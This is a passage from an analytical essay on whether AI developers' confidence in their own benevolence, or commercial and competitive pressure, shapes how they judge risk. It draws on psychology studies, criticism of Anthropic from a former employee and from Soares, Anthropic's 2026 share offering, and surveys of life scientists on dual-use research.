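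The strength of the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk is less clear outside such experiments. Efendic and colleagues give the original correlation as −0.74, with a range of uncertainty from −0.92 to −0.30. But *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey of illegal file-sharing, reports an average correlation of only −0.12 across many kinds of behaviour. Its own results were −0.15 for music and −0.20 for electronic books. At −0.20, ratings of benefits account for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of risks. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found the link in several areas of life, but its strength depended on people's capacity for cognitive reflection, meaning how readily they check a first intuition. AI researchers may therefore not show the link to the same degree as the public.

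Experts' feelings also seem to influence how they judge risk. *The Affect Heuristic* (2002), by Slovic and colleagues, describes a survey of British toxicologists, who tended to rate chemicals as less risky when they rated them as more beneficial. The toxicologists also judged the danger of tiny doses, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. They should have rated nearly all of these doses as harmless, but they rated the danger higher for chemicals they felt worse about. AI developers are more personally attached to their technology than toxicologists are to the chemicals they assess, so their feelings might influence them more.

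The affect heuristic concerns a person's feelings about a technology, though, not their opinion of their own character. Someone who loved AI but did not believe in their own goodness would be just as prone to it. The heuristic is mainly relevant to the belief that one's work will do great good.

AI leaders also do not show the expected pattern, at least in public. Someone who relied on the heuristic would call the benefits of AI large and the risks small, but Amodei calls both enormous, and Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe in double digits shortly before joining Anthropic. Their risk estimates might be higher still if they liked the technology less, but nobody can tell from the estimates alone. The heuristic may affect small judgments made under deadline, such as whether an odd test result deserves another week of work, more than the broad estimates leaders give in essays and interviews.

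### Most people think they are more moral than average

When a developer says it is more responsible than its competitors, it is making a comparison that most people get wrong about themselves. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on moral traits, such as honesty, and on traits related to competence or sociability. Some of the gap between the two ratings could be reasonable, because people know more about themselves than about strangers, and the researchers tried to allow for this. They still concluded that nearly everyone inflated their own moral qualities, and did so more than for their other qualities.

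People may keep believing they are good despite strong evidence to the contrary. Sedikides and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, found that English prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the public on traits such as honesty, kindness and generosity. The exception was obeying the law, where they rated themselves about equal.

An obvious weakness of these studies is that nobody has an objective measure of how moral the participants were. Participants can also define vague words like "honest" and "fair" in ways that flatter themselves. And most members of a group can be above its average if a few are very bad, although no more than half can be above the median.

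Believing in one's own goodness is weak evidence of being good, because nearly everyone believes it. If 95 per cent of trustworthy people and 90 per cent of untrustworthy people think they are more moral than average, then learning that someone thinks this should raise the estimated chance that they are trustworthy from 50 per cent to only about 51. Likewise, a developer's confidence in its own character should barely change anyone's opinion of it, including its own. Its record may be good evidence, but the company is likely to interpret that record generously.

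### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, has applied this argument to Anthropic in detail. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research tools. Zarkesh resigned in 2026 and about three months later published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh (2026) grants that Anthropic began with a sincere premise, that it selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei is deeply motivated by care for the world, but argues that the trouble grows out of these good qualities.

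If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, the reasoning goes, then keeping it ahead is itself a good deed. Any safety measure that might let a rival overtake it therefore has a moral downside as well as a commercial one. Compromises become easier to justify, and a decision that risks falling behind needs very strong reasons. The argument doesn't depend on greed, so even someone who gave away their whole salary would find it persuasive.

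Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Later it came to think it desirable to advance towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Zarkesh also says that safety policies gave way to competitive pressure, and cites Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

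Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a standing reason to think badly of its rivals' motives, because the better OpenAI looks, the weaker Anthropic's case for racing it becomes. Employees have a personal stake too, since "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh admits to recognizing the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving.

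Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies guard these figures because they show how fast their basic models are improving, and OpenAI published them with no assurance that anyone would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" and a possible basis for an agreement to slow down together, but fears that Anthropic's staff will find it hard to trust the gesture and will find plausible reasons to reject any agreement that would mean giving up their lead.

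The letter is limited evidence for this view. The changes in strategy are real, but commercial pressure alone could explain them, as Zarkesh's phrase "competitive pressures" suggests. Anthropic might also have changed its mind because it learned something. Suspicion of OpenAI can also be justified, and Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may favour a rule based on perplexity because it expects to do well under one. Outsiders would find it hard to tell accurate suspicion of a rival from convenient suspicion. One way to test for the difference would be to show Anthropic's staff a safety proposal without naming the company behind it, then see whether their opinion of it fell when they learned that it came from OpenAI.

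Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with placing outside evaluators inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. These acts fit badly with the idea that the company cannot bring itself to risk its lead. Zarkesh still doubts that Anthropic's overall effect has been good, arguing that it sped up the race and that its hostility to competitors and to China has made cooperation harder. But Zarkesh thinks the company could do great good if it stopped needing its rivals to be worse, and does not ask it to close.

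### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Anthropic has not behaved as its leaders' stated beliefs require. Soares notes that AI leaders acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, yet excuse building them by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares has no confident answer on whether building them for that reason could be moral, but argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

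One of Soares's examples is a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. If Soares describes the exchange fairly, Amodei responded to a question about a hazard by defending his company. One would expect that slip from someone who treats doubts about the technology as doubts about himself, but also from any chief executive on television.

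Zarkesh thinks good people at Anthropic misjudge their rivals and their own effect on the world, while Soares thinks its leaders have admitted that the danger is very large but do not act accordingly. Soares's complaint could hold even if the leaders estimate the risk accurately. Self-flattery could cause such a failure to act, but so could money or a belief that nothing more would work. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and eleven days after Soares's post he announced the delay in training, so the disagreement is partly about how much effort is enough.

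### Small effects and frequent self-doubt

One good reply from defenders of the companies is that the laboratory effects are mostly small and some may not exist. Moral licensing nearly vanishes when researchers correct for publication bias, and the affect heuristic is weak in many areas of life. A careful organisation with written procedures and several reviewers might remove any bias that remains.

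Small biases can matter when several of them push the same way. Suppose a project has a true expected benefit of 100 units and a true expected harm of 120, so it should not go ahead. If its assessors overrate the benefit by 10 per cent and underrate both the probability and the severity of harm by 10 per cent, they will put the benefit at 110 and the harm at about 97, and approve the project. Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out. It helps much less if the company hired all the reviewers for their belief in the same mission. Even unbiased errors are dangerous when the most optimistic of several developers can act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The 10 per cent figures are only illustrative, and the example shows that a serious distortion is possible, not that one has occurred.

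The other reply is that many people at these companies doubt what they are doing. Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that both were "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's view that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who runs Anthropic's stress tests of alignment, agreed publicly while still working there. According to the journalist Yashar Ali (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem. Days later Joe Benton, a former manager of a safety team at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards (*Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, The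 New Indian Express, 2026).

Hubinger's estimate is higher than most outsiders would give, and an employee who says such things in public is not protecting the company's image. This is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of idealists blind to danger. But a person can doubt the technology without doubting the company. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone may be all the more certain that careful people like their colleagues should build it. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which she thinks clings to its founding mission of safety while building ever more powerful agents.

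The people who most openly doubted Anthropic itself, such as Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh, had left or were leaving. Doubters may be more likely to leave, which would make opinion inside the company more confident over time. Carlsmith, who feared the echo chamber before joining, took precautions against this. But people who have resigned also have a motive, since it is more comfortable to believe that one left a harmful company than that one gave up a chance to do good. Motivated reasoning could therefore affect Zarkesh's judgment of Anthropic after leaving as easily as it did while Zarkesh worked there.

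Critics also have to avoid treating a developer's confidence as a symptom of distorted judgment and its self-doubt as a disguise for it, because then nothing could refute their argument. They have to hold to the prediction that developers see dangers from outsiders more readily than dangers from themselves. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan counts somewhat against that prediction. So does Amodei's request for mandatory testing by outsiders, since people who were sure of their own judgment would have less reason to ask for it.

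## The view that money and competition matter more than belief

Some critics think developers' beliefs about their own benevolence rarely change what they do, and so rarely matter to anyone else. In their view, the need for enormous sums of money and the need to keep up with rivals determine most of a frontier company's decisions about risk. A company with well-meaning leaders would therefore release much the same models, at much the same time, as one with cynical leaders.

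This view has two versions. In one, developers sincerely want to be careful, but commercial pressure prevents it. Altman called the rivalry between AI companies a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but OpenAI remains in the race. In the other, companies talk about their good intentions as a sales pitch, because it attracts idealistic engineers, reassures nervous customers and may persuade lawmakers to go easier on them.

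Developers who move fast because competition forces them to would be expected to welcome a law that slows everyone down, while those who talk about safety only for their image would praise regulation in general but resist any rule that costs them money. Anthropic's support for California's law on frontier AI fits the competition explanation better, although a leading company may also like rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

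A small model shows when caring about safety can make a difference. Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a model. C is what the delay costs it. R is what it gets back commercially, through a better reputation or easier hiring. V is the good the delay does for everyone else, and w is the weight the company gives to that good. It delays if

R + wV > C

A company that cares only about profit has a w of zero and delays only if R is greater than C. Suppose R is 6 and, for a company that does care, wV is 5. Both companies would accept a delay costing 4 and reject one costing 20. They act differently only when the cost is between 6 and 11. Someone who thinks developers are trapped believes competition pushes the cost of delay above that range for most important decisions. Someone who thinks benevolence is a sales pitch believes w is close to zero and R explains any caution the public sees.

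### Fifteen interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers

In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers from companies, universities and civil society about their views on controlling dangerous technology in their own fields. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field, and four fifths worked in the United States. Nathan and Hyams started with their own and colleagues' contacts, asked for further names, and then looked for people who would make the group more varied, though they did not try to make it representative. They interviewed each person for 30 to 80 minutes and sorted the responses into four themes.

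They called the first motive the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that can displace interest in how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy a mixture of "boring and distressing" and would have preferred never to think about it. Another interviewee thought the joy of discovery was so strong that scientists would find a reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. This motive could make people careless even without a desire for money or a belief in their own goodness.

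The second theme was self-government. An AI researcher said it was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening, and a biologist complained that scientists couldn't get anyone else to govern them. Several people pointed to a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order, which covers about 80 per cent of orders. One of its founders recalled confronting people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. Almost nobody suggested, without prompting, that the public should have a say in the risks it would bear.

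The third theme was incentives, especially economic ones, which interviewees mostly used to explain researchers' behavior. Technical work paid best, they said, so it attracted the best problem-solvers. One interviewee described people with technical skills and an interest in policy leaving Washington for Californian salaries. A microbiologist gave an "altruistic" reason for following the rules, that a catastrophe would affect scientists along with everyone else. As Nathan and Hyams observe, many people would call that self-interest. Interviewees took a kinder view of incentives in universities, where, one argued, researchers who ignore the rules lose their funding. The AI researcher who found policy boring, a senior academic who also worked in industry, hesitated when asked what could make AI safer now, then suggested regulating big technology companies.

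The fourth theme covered moral norms, persuasion, and influences such as disasters, academic fashion and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good. A senior biologist preferred reforms that also benefited the people they governed, and did not try to convince anyone by argument. When the interviewer pointed out that something must have convinced the biologist in the first place, the biologist agreed and joked about understanding other people's minds better than their own.

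People who did care about policy tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, a habit Nathan and Hyams call "exceptionalism". They often criticised a neighbouring field. One researcher who had watched rules develop for DNA synthesis was "amazed" that protein designers had nothing similar. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the few who care. If scientists do hide their concern, people in AI may also underestimate how much their rivals care, which would make the argument that "someone more careless will build it" look stronger than it is.

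The interviews give the incentive view some support, but only indirectly, because they record what 15 people thought motivated their colleagues, and those people could be wrong. Blaming incentives is also comfortable, as Nathan and Hyams point out, because it puts the responsibility elsewhere. An executive who says that the race leaves no choice gets the same comfort. The AI interviews are also old, since the journal received the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when far less money depended on what an AI researcher thought about risk.

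### Whether investors leave only profit-maximisers at the frontier

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, gives a reason why good intentions might not survive. It argues that investors and suppliers of computing power, who have leverage over AI companies, must justify enormous spending and so will back the companies likely to earn the most. A company that gives up profit for safety will then struggle to raise money, fall behind and stop being a frontier company. Even if nobody became greedy, the companies still at the frontier would be those that had put profit first, whatever reasons they gave themselves.

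The best example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman had returned and most of the directors responsible were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper arguing that the directors had damaged the mission they were there to protect, because Altman stayed while the board members and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. The directors had the legal power to overrule the investors but could not enforce their decision. It is less clear that the dispute was about safety, since an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust.

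The investor argument has several weaknesses. It works best in a perfectly competitive market, where any company that gives up some profit soon loses its place. Frontier AI has only a few companies, which can afford some unprofitable choices. A company's rivals may face the same worried staff. A careful company also sometimes earns more, because customers dislike unreliable models.

Investors have also accepted terms that a strict profit-maximiser would not offer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so investors who disliked a safety decision could sell their shares but could not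 outvote the founders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board.

Anthropic also did not urgently need investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out during the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Even if it received all of the $107 billion that investors put in that November, it would have had less than a third of that sum. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that plentiful capital has allowed unusual ideologies to survive inside AI companies, and that these companies have only about one more round of funding before they must become profitable. The investor argument could therefore become correct within a few years even if it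 was wrong about 2026.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by money. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could put customers off.

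Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms looks like a case in which values changed a decision. A cynic can reply that it pleased the company's staff and many of its customers, but it also risked the hostility of the company's own government, and a company that cared only about profit could easily have accepted the terms. The refusal concerned what a customer might do with the models, though, and a company could be firm about that while being much less willing to slow its own research.

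### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to NPR, the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately, and each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. Its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of nearly $44 million each, although the total may include the founders' stakes. If news of a safety delay cut the share price by 5 per cent, someone with the average holding would lose about $2.2 million on paper.

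Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that decisions that helped safety but hurt profits would move the share price and give investors a reason to press the company. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" and said that a stronger financial position made it more determined to do the right thing. Both could be right, since the new money makes Anthropic less dependent on its next investor, while a daily share price gives thousands of employees a new reason to worry about bad news.

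The founders' control also makes their beliefs more important. They can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, so Tallarita can imagine founders and employees joining forces against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the law professor Ann Lipton thinks the founders and the trust hold the real power, and that outsiders can only choose whether to trust them to balance society's interests. If she is right, the company's structure has weakened the pressure that was supposed to make belief irrelevant, leaving decisions to depend on the founders' judgment and their own very large fortunes.

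Readers of the filing disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been with investors. Nolan was struck that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that people inside the company shared the concern. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders and very little about the dangers to everyone else. Companies write these filings to inform investors, and listing every danger helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warnings and omissions are little evidence of how much Anthropic cares about harm to the public.

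Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic seemed to play down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. This suggests that the company adjusts its message to its audience, which fits the sales-pitch version of the view. But if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was more willing to give up profit than it wanted investors to think, so its interest in safety was not purely cosmetic.

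The filing also contains good evidence for the trapped version. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run. The delay is a small exception, but we would not expect it if the trapped version were right.

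Some of Anthropic's old allies think it has already given in to commercial and competitive pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a split between the company and parts of the AI safety movement, which had supplied most of its early employees. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

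Adler was relaying researchers' opinions, and their fear might only mean that they expect Anthropic to reach dangerous AI first. The report from inside the company bears more directly on incentives. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Money might have changed the early employees' minds, but the culture would also weaken if they kept their views and the company hired thousands of people who had never cared as much about safety.

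### Telling belief and incentive apart

If money explains how AI developers think about risk, researchers with no stake in a company should think differently. Nathan and Hyams's interviews give some reason to doubt this, since they also found people absorbed in building things and impatient with policy in fields where few researchers get rich. A larger study could ask academics and company staff to assess the same dangerous project. If both groups made the same excuses for it, that would suggest people don't need to own shares to make them.

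Such a result would not show that belief in one's own goodness was the cause, because career pressure or curiosity could also explain it. Academics need grants and publications, and life scientists report career pressures too. In AI, it may also be difficult to find senior academics with no ties to industry, as the example of the researcher who works in both shows.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same engineers, chips and customers, but they do not always act alike. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI postponed its own offering. OpenAI published the perplexity figures that Zarkesh's letter praised. These differences show that competition leaves companies some choice. They also don't closely match how highly each company thinks of itself, since publishing the figures was the more cooperative act and it came from OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left because they did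 not trust its leaders.

The comparison cannot establish that belief accounts for the differences. The two companies also differ in their finances, products and legal troubles, and there are too few frontier companies for these other differences to average out. Following one company over time removes some of these problems. Anthropic described itself in much the same way before and after its share offering, but it announced the training delay only afterwards. That fits the prediction that caution depends on what a company can afford. But a company with no concern for safety would have had little reason to use its new financial freedom to delay training, so belief and money may both have been necessary in this case.

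The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises engineers on whether to join a frontier company, argues that pressure to advance AI can distort everything the company's employees think. It cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, as someone who noticed this firsthand. If people become more worried about AI soon after resigning, without learning anything new about the technology, something about the job was probably suppressing their worry.

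Money may not be the reason that employees become critical of a company after resigning. They lose a salary, colleagues and a daily reason to think the work worthwhile at about the same time, and many leave because their views have already changed. Shares could help separate these influences, because former employees may keep them. If someone turns critical while still owning a fortune in company stock, that is evidence against the financial explanation, while turning critical only after selling is evidence for it.

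The offering makes a better test possible. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so a researcher could anonymously ask them to estimate the risk before and after they sold, and compare people with large and small stakes. But early employees probably have the most shares, and they also came disproportionately from the safety movement, so the people with the most money at stake may also be the ones who believed most strongly in the mission. To separate the effects of money and belief, the researcher would need to know what each person thought before joining, and few people have left a record as detailed as the one Carlsmith published in 2025.

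## Do well-meaning life scientists notice the dangers of their own work?

Few university biologists would get rich from a risky experiment, and they commonly see their research as good for humanity. If good intentions help people notice hazards, these scientists should be good at noticing them. Since 2004, several research teams have asked life scientists what they know about the possible misuse of biology and whether they think about it in their own work.

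The studies distinguish biosafety, which is about preventing laboratory accidents, from biosecurity, which is about preventing people from deliberately misusing materials or findings.

### Placing the danger elsewhere

Between October 2004 and May 2005, Dando and Rappert ran 25 seminars for staff and postgraduates, all but one at British universities (*Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, 2005). They showed slides about the mousepox experiment and other disputed work, asked whether scientists should have done or published it, and recorded the discussion. Earlier interviews had suggested that few British biologists knew about such issues, so people answering a questionnaire might not yet have formed opinions on them.

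They wrote that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment. Participants said little about biological weapons, and those who raised the subject mostly saw the danger elsewhere, in cheap, simple technology or in countries with weak rules. One contrasted such places with "responsible institutions such as universities". A few worried that publications could guide terrorists, but nobody explained how research might contribute to a weapon, even to reject the idea.

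Investigators later attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. Marris and colleagues point out that such a respectable employer would pass the customer checks DNA companies use to keep out terrorists. The seminar participants could not have known about Ivins, but his case shows the weakness of assuming that danger comes from less responsible places.

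When the discussion turned to reviewing experiments before they began, participants raised seven objections:

- Somebody will do the experiment anyway.
- Scientists have to do the experiment to be sure that it works.
- The experiment alerts governments to a danger.
- The results help people design countermeasures.
- A review would hinder well-meaning scientists without stopping malicious ones.
- A review would condemn a useful technology because of one possible misuse.
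- A review would come too late, because nobody can take back an idea once it is known.

Dando and Rappert counted how often different people made each argument in 15 of the seminars. Only the first came up more than ten times, and the next three came up between five and ten times.

They also tested how firmly participants believed that research was inevitable by pointing out that governments choose what to fund, and by comparing the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money available for studying likely weapons. This rarely led to much discussion, and direct challenges tended to end it. Yet some participants argued that publishing was fairly safe because other laboratories find it hard to repeat an experiment from a paper. If that is right, deciding not to do or publish an experiment might delay its misuse considerably.

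AI companies conclude from the same premise that they should build the technology themselves. The biologists mostly concluded that controls were futile, and in the remarks included in the paper, no one claimed that the work was safer in their own hands. A flattering self-image is easier to see in one participant's objection to national review, which was that the only scientists likely to submit their proposals were "the very sorts of people we don't need to worry about".

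The seminars were useful for collecting arguments, but they couldn't reliably show how many people believed them, because a few confident speakers could have made a whole room seem to agree. Dando and Rappert also never asked their main questions directly, so they had to infer the answers from what people said. They suggested that scientists who see their work as benefiting humanity would respond carefully if they came to see greater dangers in it. This is close to the view that good intentions are protective, and a much larger American survey gives some evidence for it.

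### Recognising a danger and acting on it

In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 of the association's life scientists to take an online survey, and 1,570 completed it. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question, about one in seven, had changed how they conducted or discussed their research because they feared that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. The government did not yet have a dual-use research policy requiring such changes.

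Nine per cent of respondents had talked less about their work, and they made up most of those who had made a change. Four per cent had decided against a particular project or experiment, and another 4 per cent had decided against working with particular people. The committee was uneasy about some of this caution, because comments from a few respondents suggested that they saw foreign scientists as the threat.

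Still, scientists were more cautious than people in the field expected. At a biosecurity conference in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such precautions.

Scientists who recognised that someone could misuse their own work were much more likely to act. About 16 per cent of those doing research considered their work dual use, and 38 per cent of that group had made a change, compared with 11 per cent of the others. This fits Dando and Rappert's expectation, although some may have started to call their work dual use only after taking precautions. If recognition leads to action, good intentions may help most once a scientist has noticed the danger.

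The survey also included a rough check on whether scientists recognised the danger. Eighty-two respondents said their research involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more harmful, that the government's biosecurity board had picked out for possible special review. About 25 of them (30 per cent) did not consider their research dual use.

These two answers are hard to reconcile, because the survey used the broad definition of dual-use research. But the description of the seven kinds was long and technical, and some respondents may not have read it properly. The board also did not assume that every experiment on its list would be a concern, so some of the 25 may have judged their own work correctly.

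Commercial pressure does not seem to have made scientists less likely to recognise the danger. Six per cent of scientists in both industry and universities reported doing one of the seven kinds of experiment, but 26 per cent of those in industry considered their research dual use, compared with 13 per cent of the academics. However, companies may do more of the applied work that is easiest to misuse, and only nine industry scientists reported an experiment from the list.

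Respondents also estimated the chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years. Their average answer was 28 per cent, though half said 10 per cent or less. The average for scientists who considered their own research dual use was within three percentage points of the overall average. If doing such research led people to play down its dangers, these scientists' estimates should have been clearly lower.

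### Why scientists preferred to oversee themselves

Respondents favoured oversight that scientists would run, and few wanted a larger role for the government. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* gives the level of support for 18 measures, including these:

| Measure | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Lead scientists make the first assessment of their own research | 87% |
| Professional societies have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
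| Scientific journals have policies on publishing it | 57% |
| Institutions provide compulsory training | 55% |
| Institutions review grant proposals for dual-use research | 41% |
| The federal government increases its oversight | 26% |
| Publication is restricted because of dual-use potential | 21% |

The most popular measure leaves the first decision to the scientist doing the work, even though three in ten respondents doing a listed experiment did not consider their work dual use. Many respondents also knew little about the self-governance they favoured. Two thirds did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code covering dual-use research. Another 85 said the AAAS had one, but it had no code of conduct for its members.

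Scientists may prefer to govern themselves for reasons other than vanity. They understand their experiments better than most officials do, and they may also be protecting things they value. In focus groups before the survey, many participants, including some who thought misuse was a pressing concern, were reluctant to sacrifice openness and the search for cures to gain more security.

In the National Academies' *Approach*, the committee said its survey should generate hypotheses rather than settle questions. Only about 16 per cent of the scientists it contacted finished the questionnaire, and it could not tell how they differed from the rest. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with pathogens or toxins on a federal control list, although the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be working with them. Some may have misunderstood the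 question or counted work they did before the controls began, but people interested in biosecurity were probably also more likely to reply. If only the 260 had changed anything, the true share among the 10,000 would be under 3 per cent.

### Knowing the debate but not applying it

By 2012, a dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals had brought dual-use research into the news. In *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca describe interviews held between October 2012 and February 2013 with 19 microbiology, virology and cell biology researchers in Switzerland. All 19 knew about the debate, but almost none had considered what it meant for their own work.

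Interviewees explained that their pathogens were mild or did not infect people, or that they studied how pathogens behave without engineering them. They had a good case, since none of their projects met the American definition of dual-use research of concern.

One interviewee recognised a possible misuse of their work during the interview. The project had found strains of a dangerous pathogen that one detection method would miss. The interviewee explained that the aim was to reveal a weakness in the method, not to provide a road map for terrorists. But a terrorist could use the finding whatever its purpose. The scientist recognised the danger soon after someone raised the subject, which suggests that nobody had asked about it before.

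All the interviewees had thought about accidents, which Swiss law regulates strictly, but none had received training on dual use. German may have added to the confusion, because it uses the same word, *Biosicherheit*, for biosafety and biosecurity.

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees favoured some regulation, and most wanted the scientific community to run it. Some interviewees did not think scientists were responsible for later misuse of their results, but also complained that scientists usually lacked a sense of social responsibility.

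Nineteen people are too few to represent a profession. They may also have been more reflective than their colleagues, because the invitation said the interviews would be about biosafety and biosecurity. This could have attracted people who had already thought about those subjects or prompted others to do so. If so, their failure to apply the debate to their own work is more striking.

Another Swiss project found that some scientists did think regularly about misuse. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, held discussions with 46 scientists from a wide range of fields. Those who worked with harmful infectious agents, and some in synthetic biology, said they considered biosecurity when designing their research and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants thought awareness was low in other fields.

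Most participants believed that scientists' duty to society went beyond the law, so a sense of responsibility does not explain why some fields paid attention to the dangers and others did not. The danger of the material seems a better explanation, since it is hard to work with a deadly virus without thinking about what it could do. Most participants also thought that scientists were best placed to judge these risks. Many doubted that even a code of conduct would be useful. The Swiss Academy of Sciences had hoped to write one with them, but published an information brochure instead.

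### Falling short of their own standard

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) used a survey to compare what scientists at a prestigious American university did with what they thought a typical colleague should do. In early 2022, the team invited 347 researchers to take the survey and received 183 responses (53 per cent). They discarded 56 from people who answered too quickly or failed an attention check.

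Of the 127 researchers who remained, 105 answered questions about one of three risks, assigned at random: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological materials, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm. The other 22 answered a different set of questions.

The survey asked how much harm could result if the researcher's laboratory was careless. Of 91 answers, 71 were "no harm at all" or "a small amount of harm". It also asked how often participants considered the risk and how often a typical scientist in their research community should. Across the three groups, only 17 of 84 people considered the risk as often as they thought a typical scientist in their community should. For deliberate misuse, 2 of 31 did. Non-faculty participants most often answered that they had never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information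 in connection with their laboratory.

Yet 82 per cent of participants at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial duty to consider deliberate misuse, and 93 per cent said the same about dangerous information. Only 13 per cent had received formal training on misuse and 7 per cent on dangerous information, compared with 70 per cent on accidents. Most participants rated their laboratory's handling of these risks as good or neutral.

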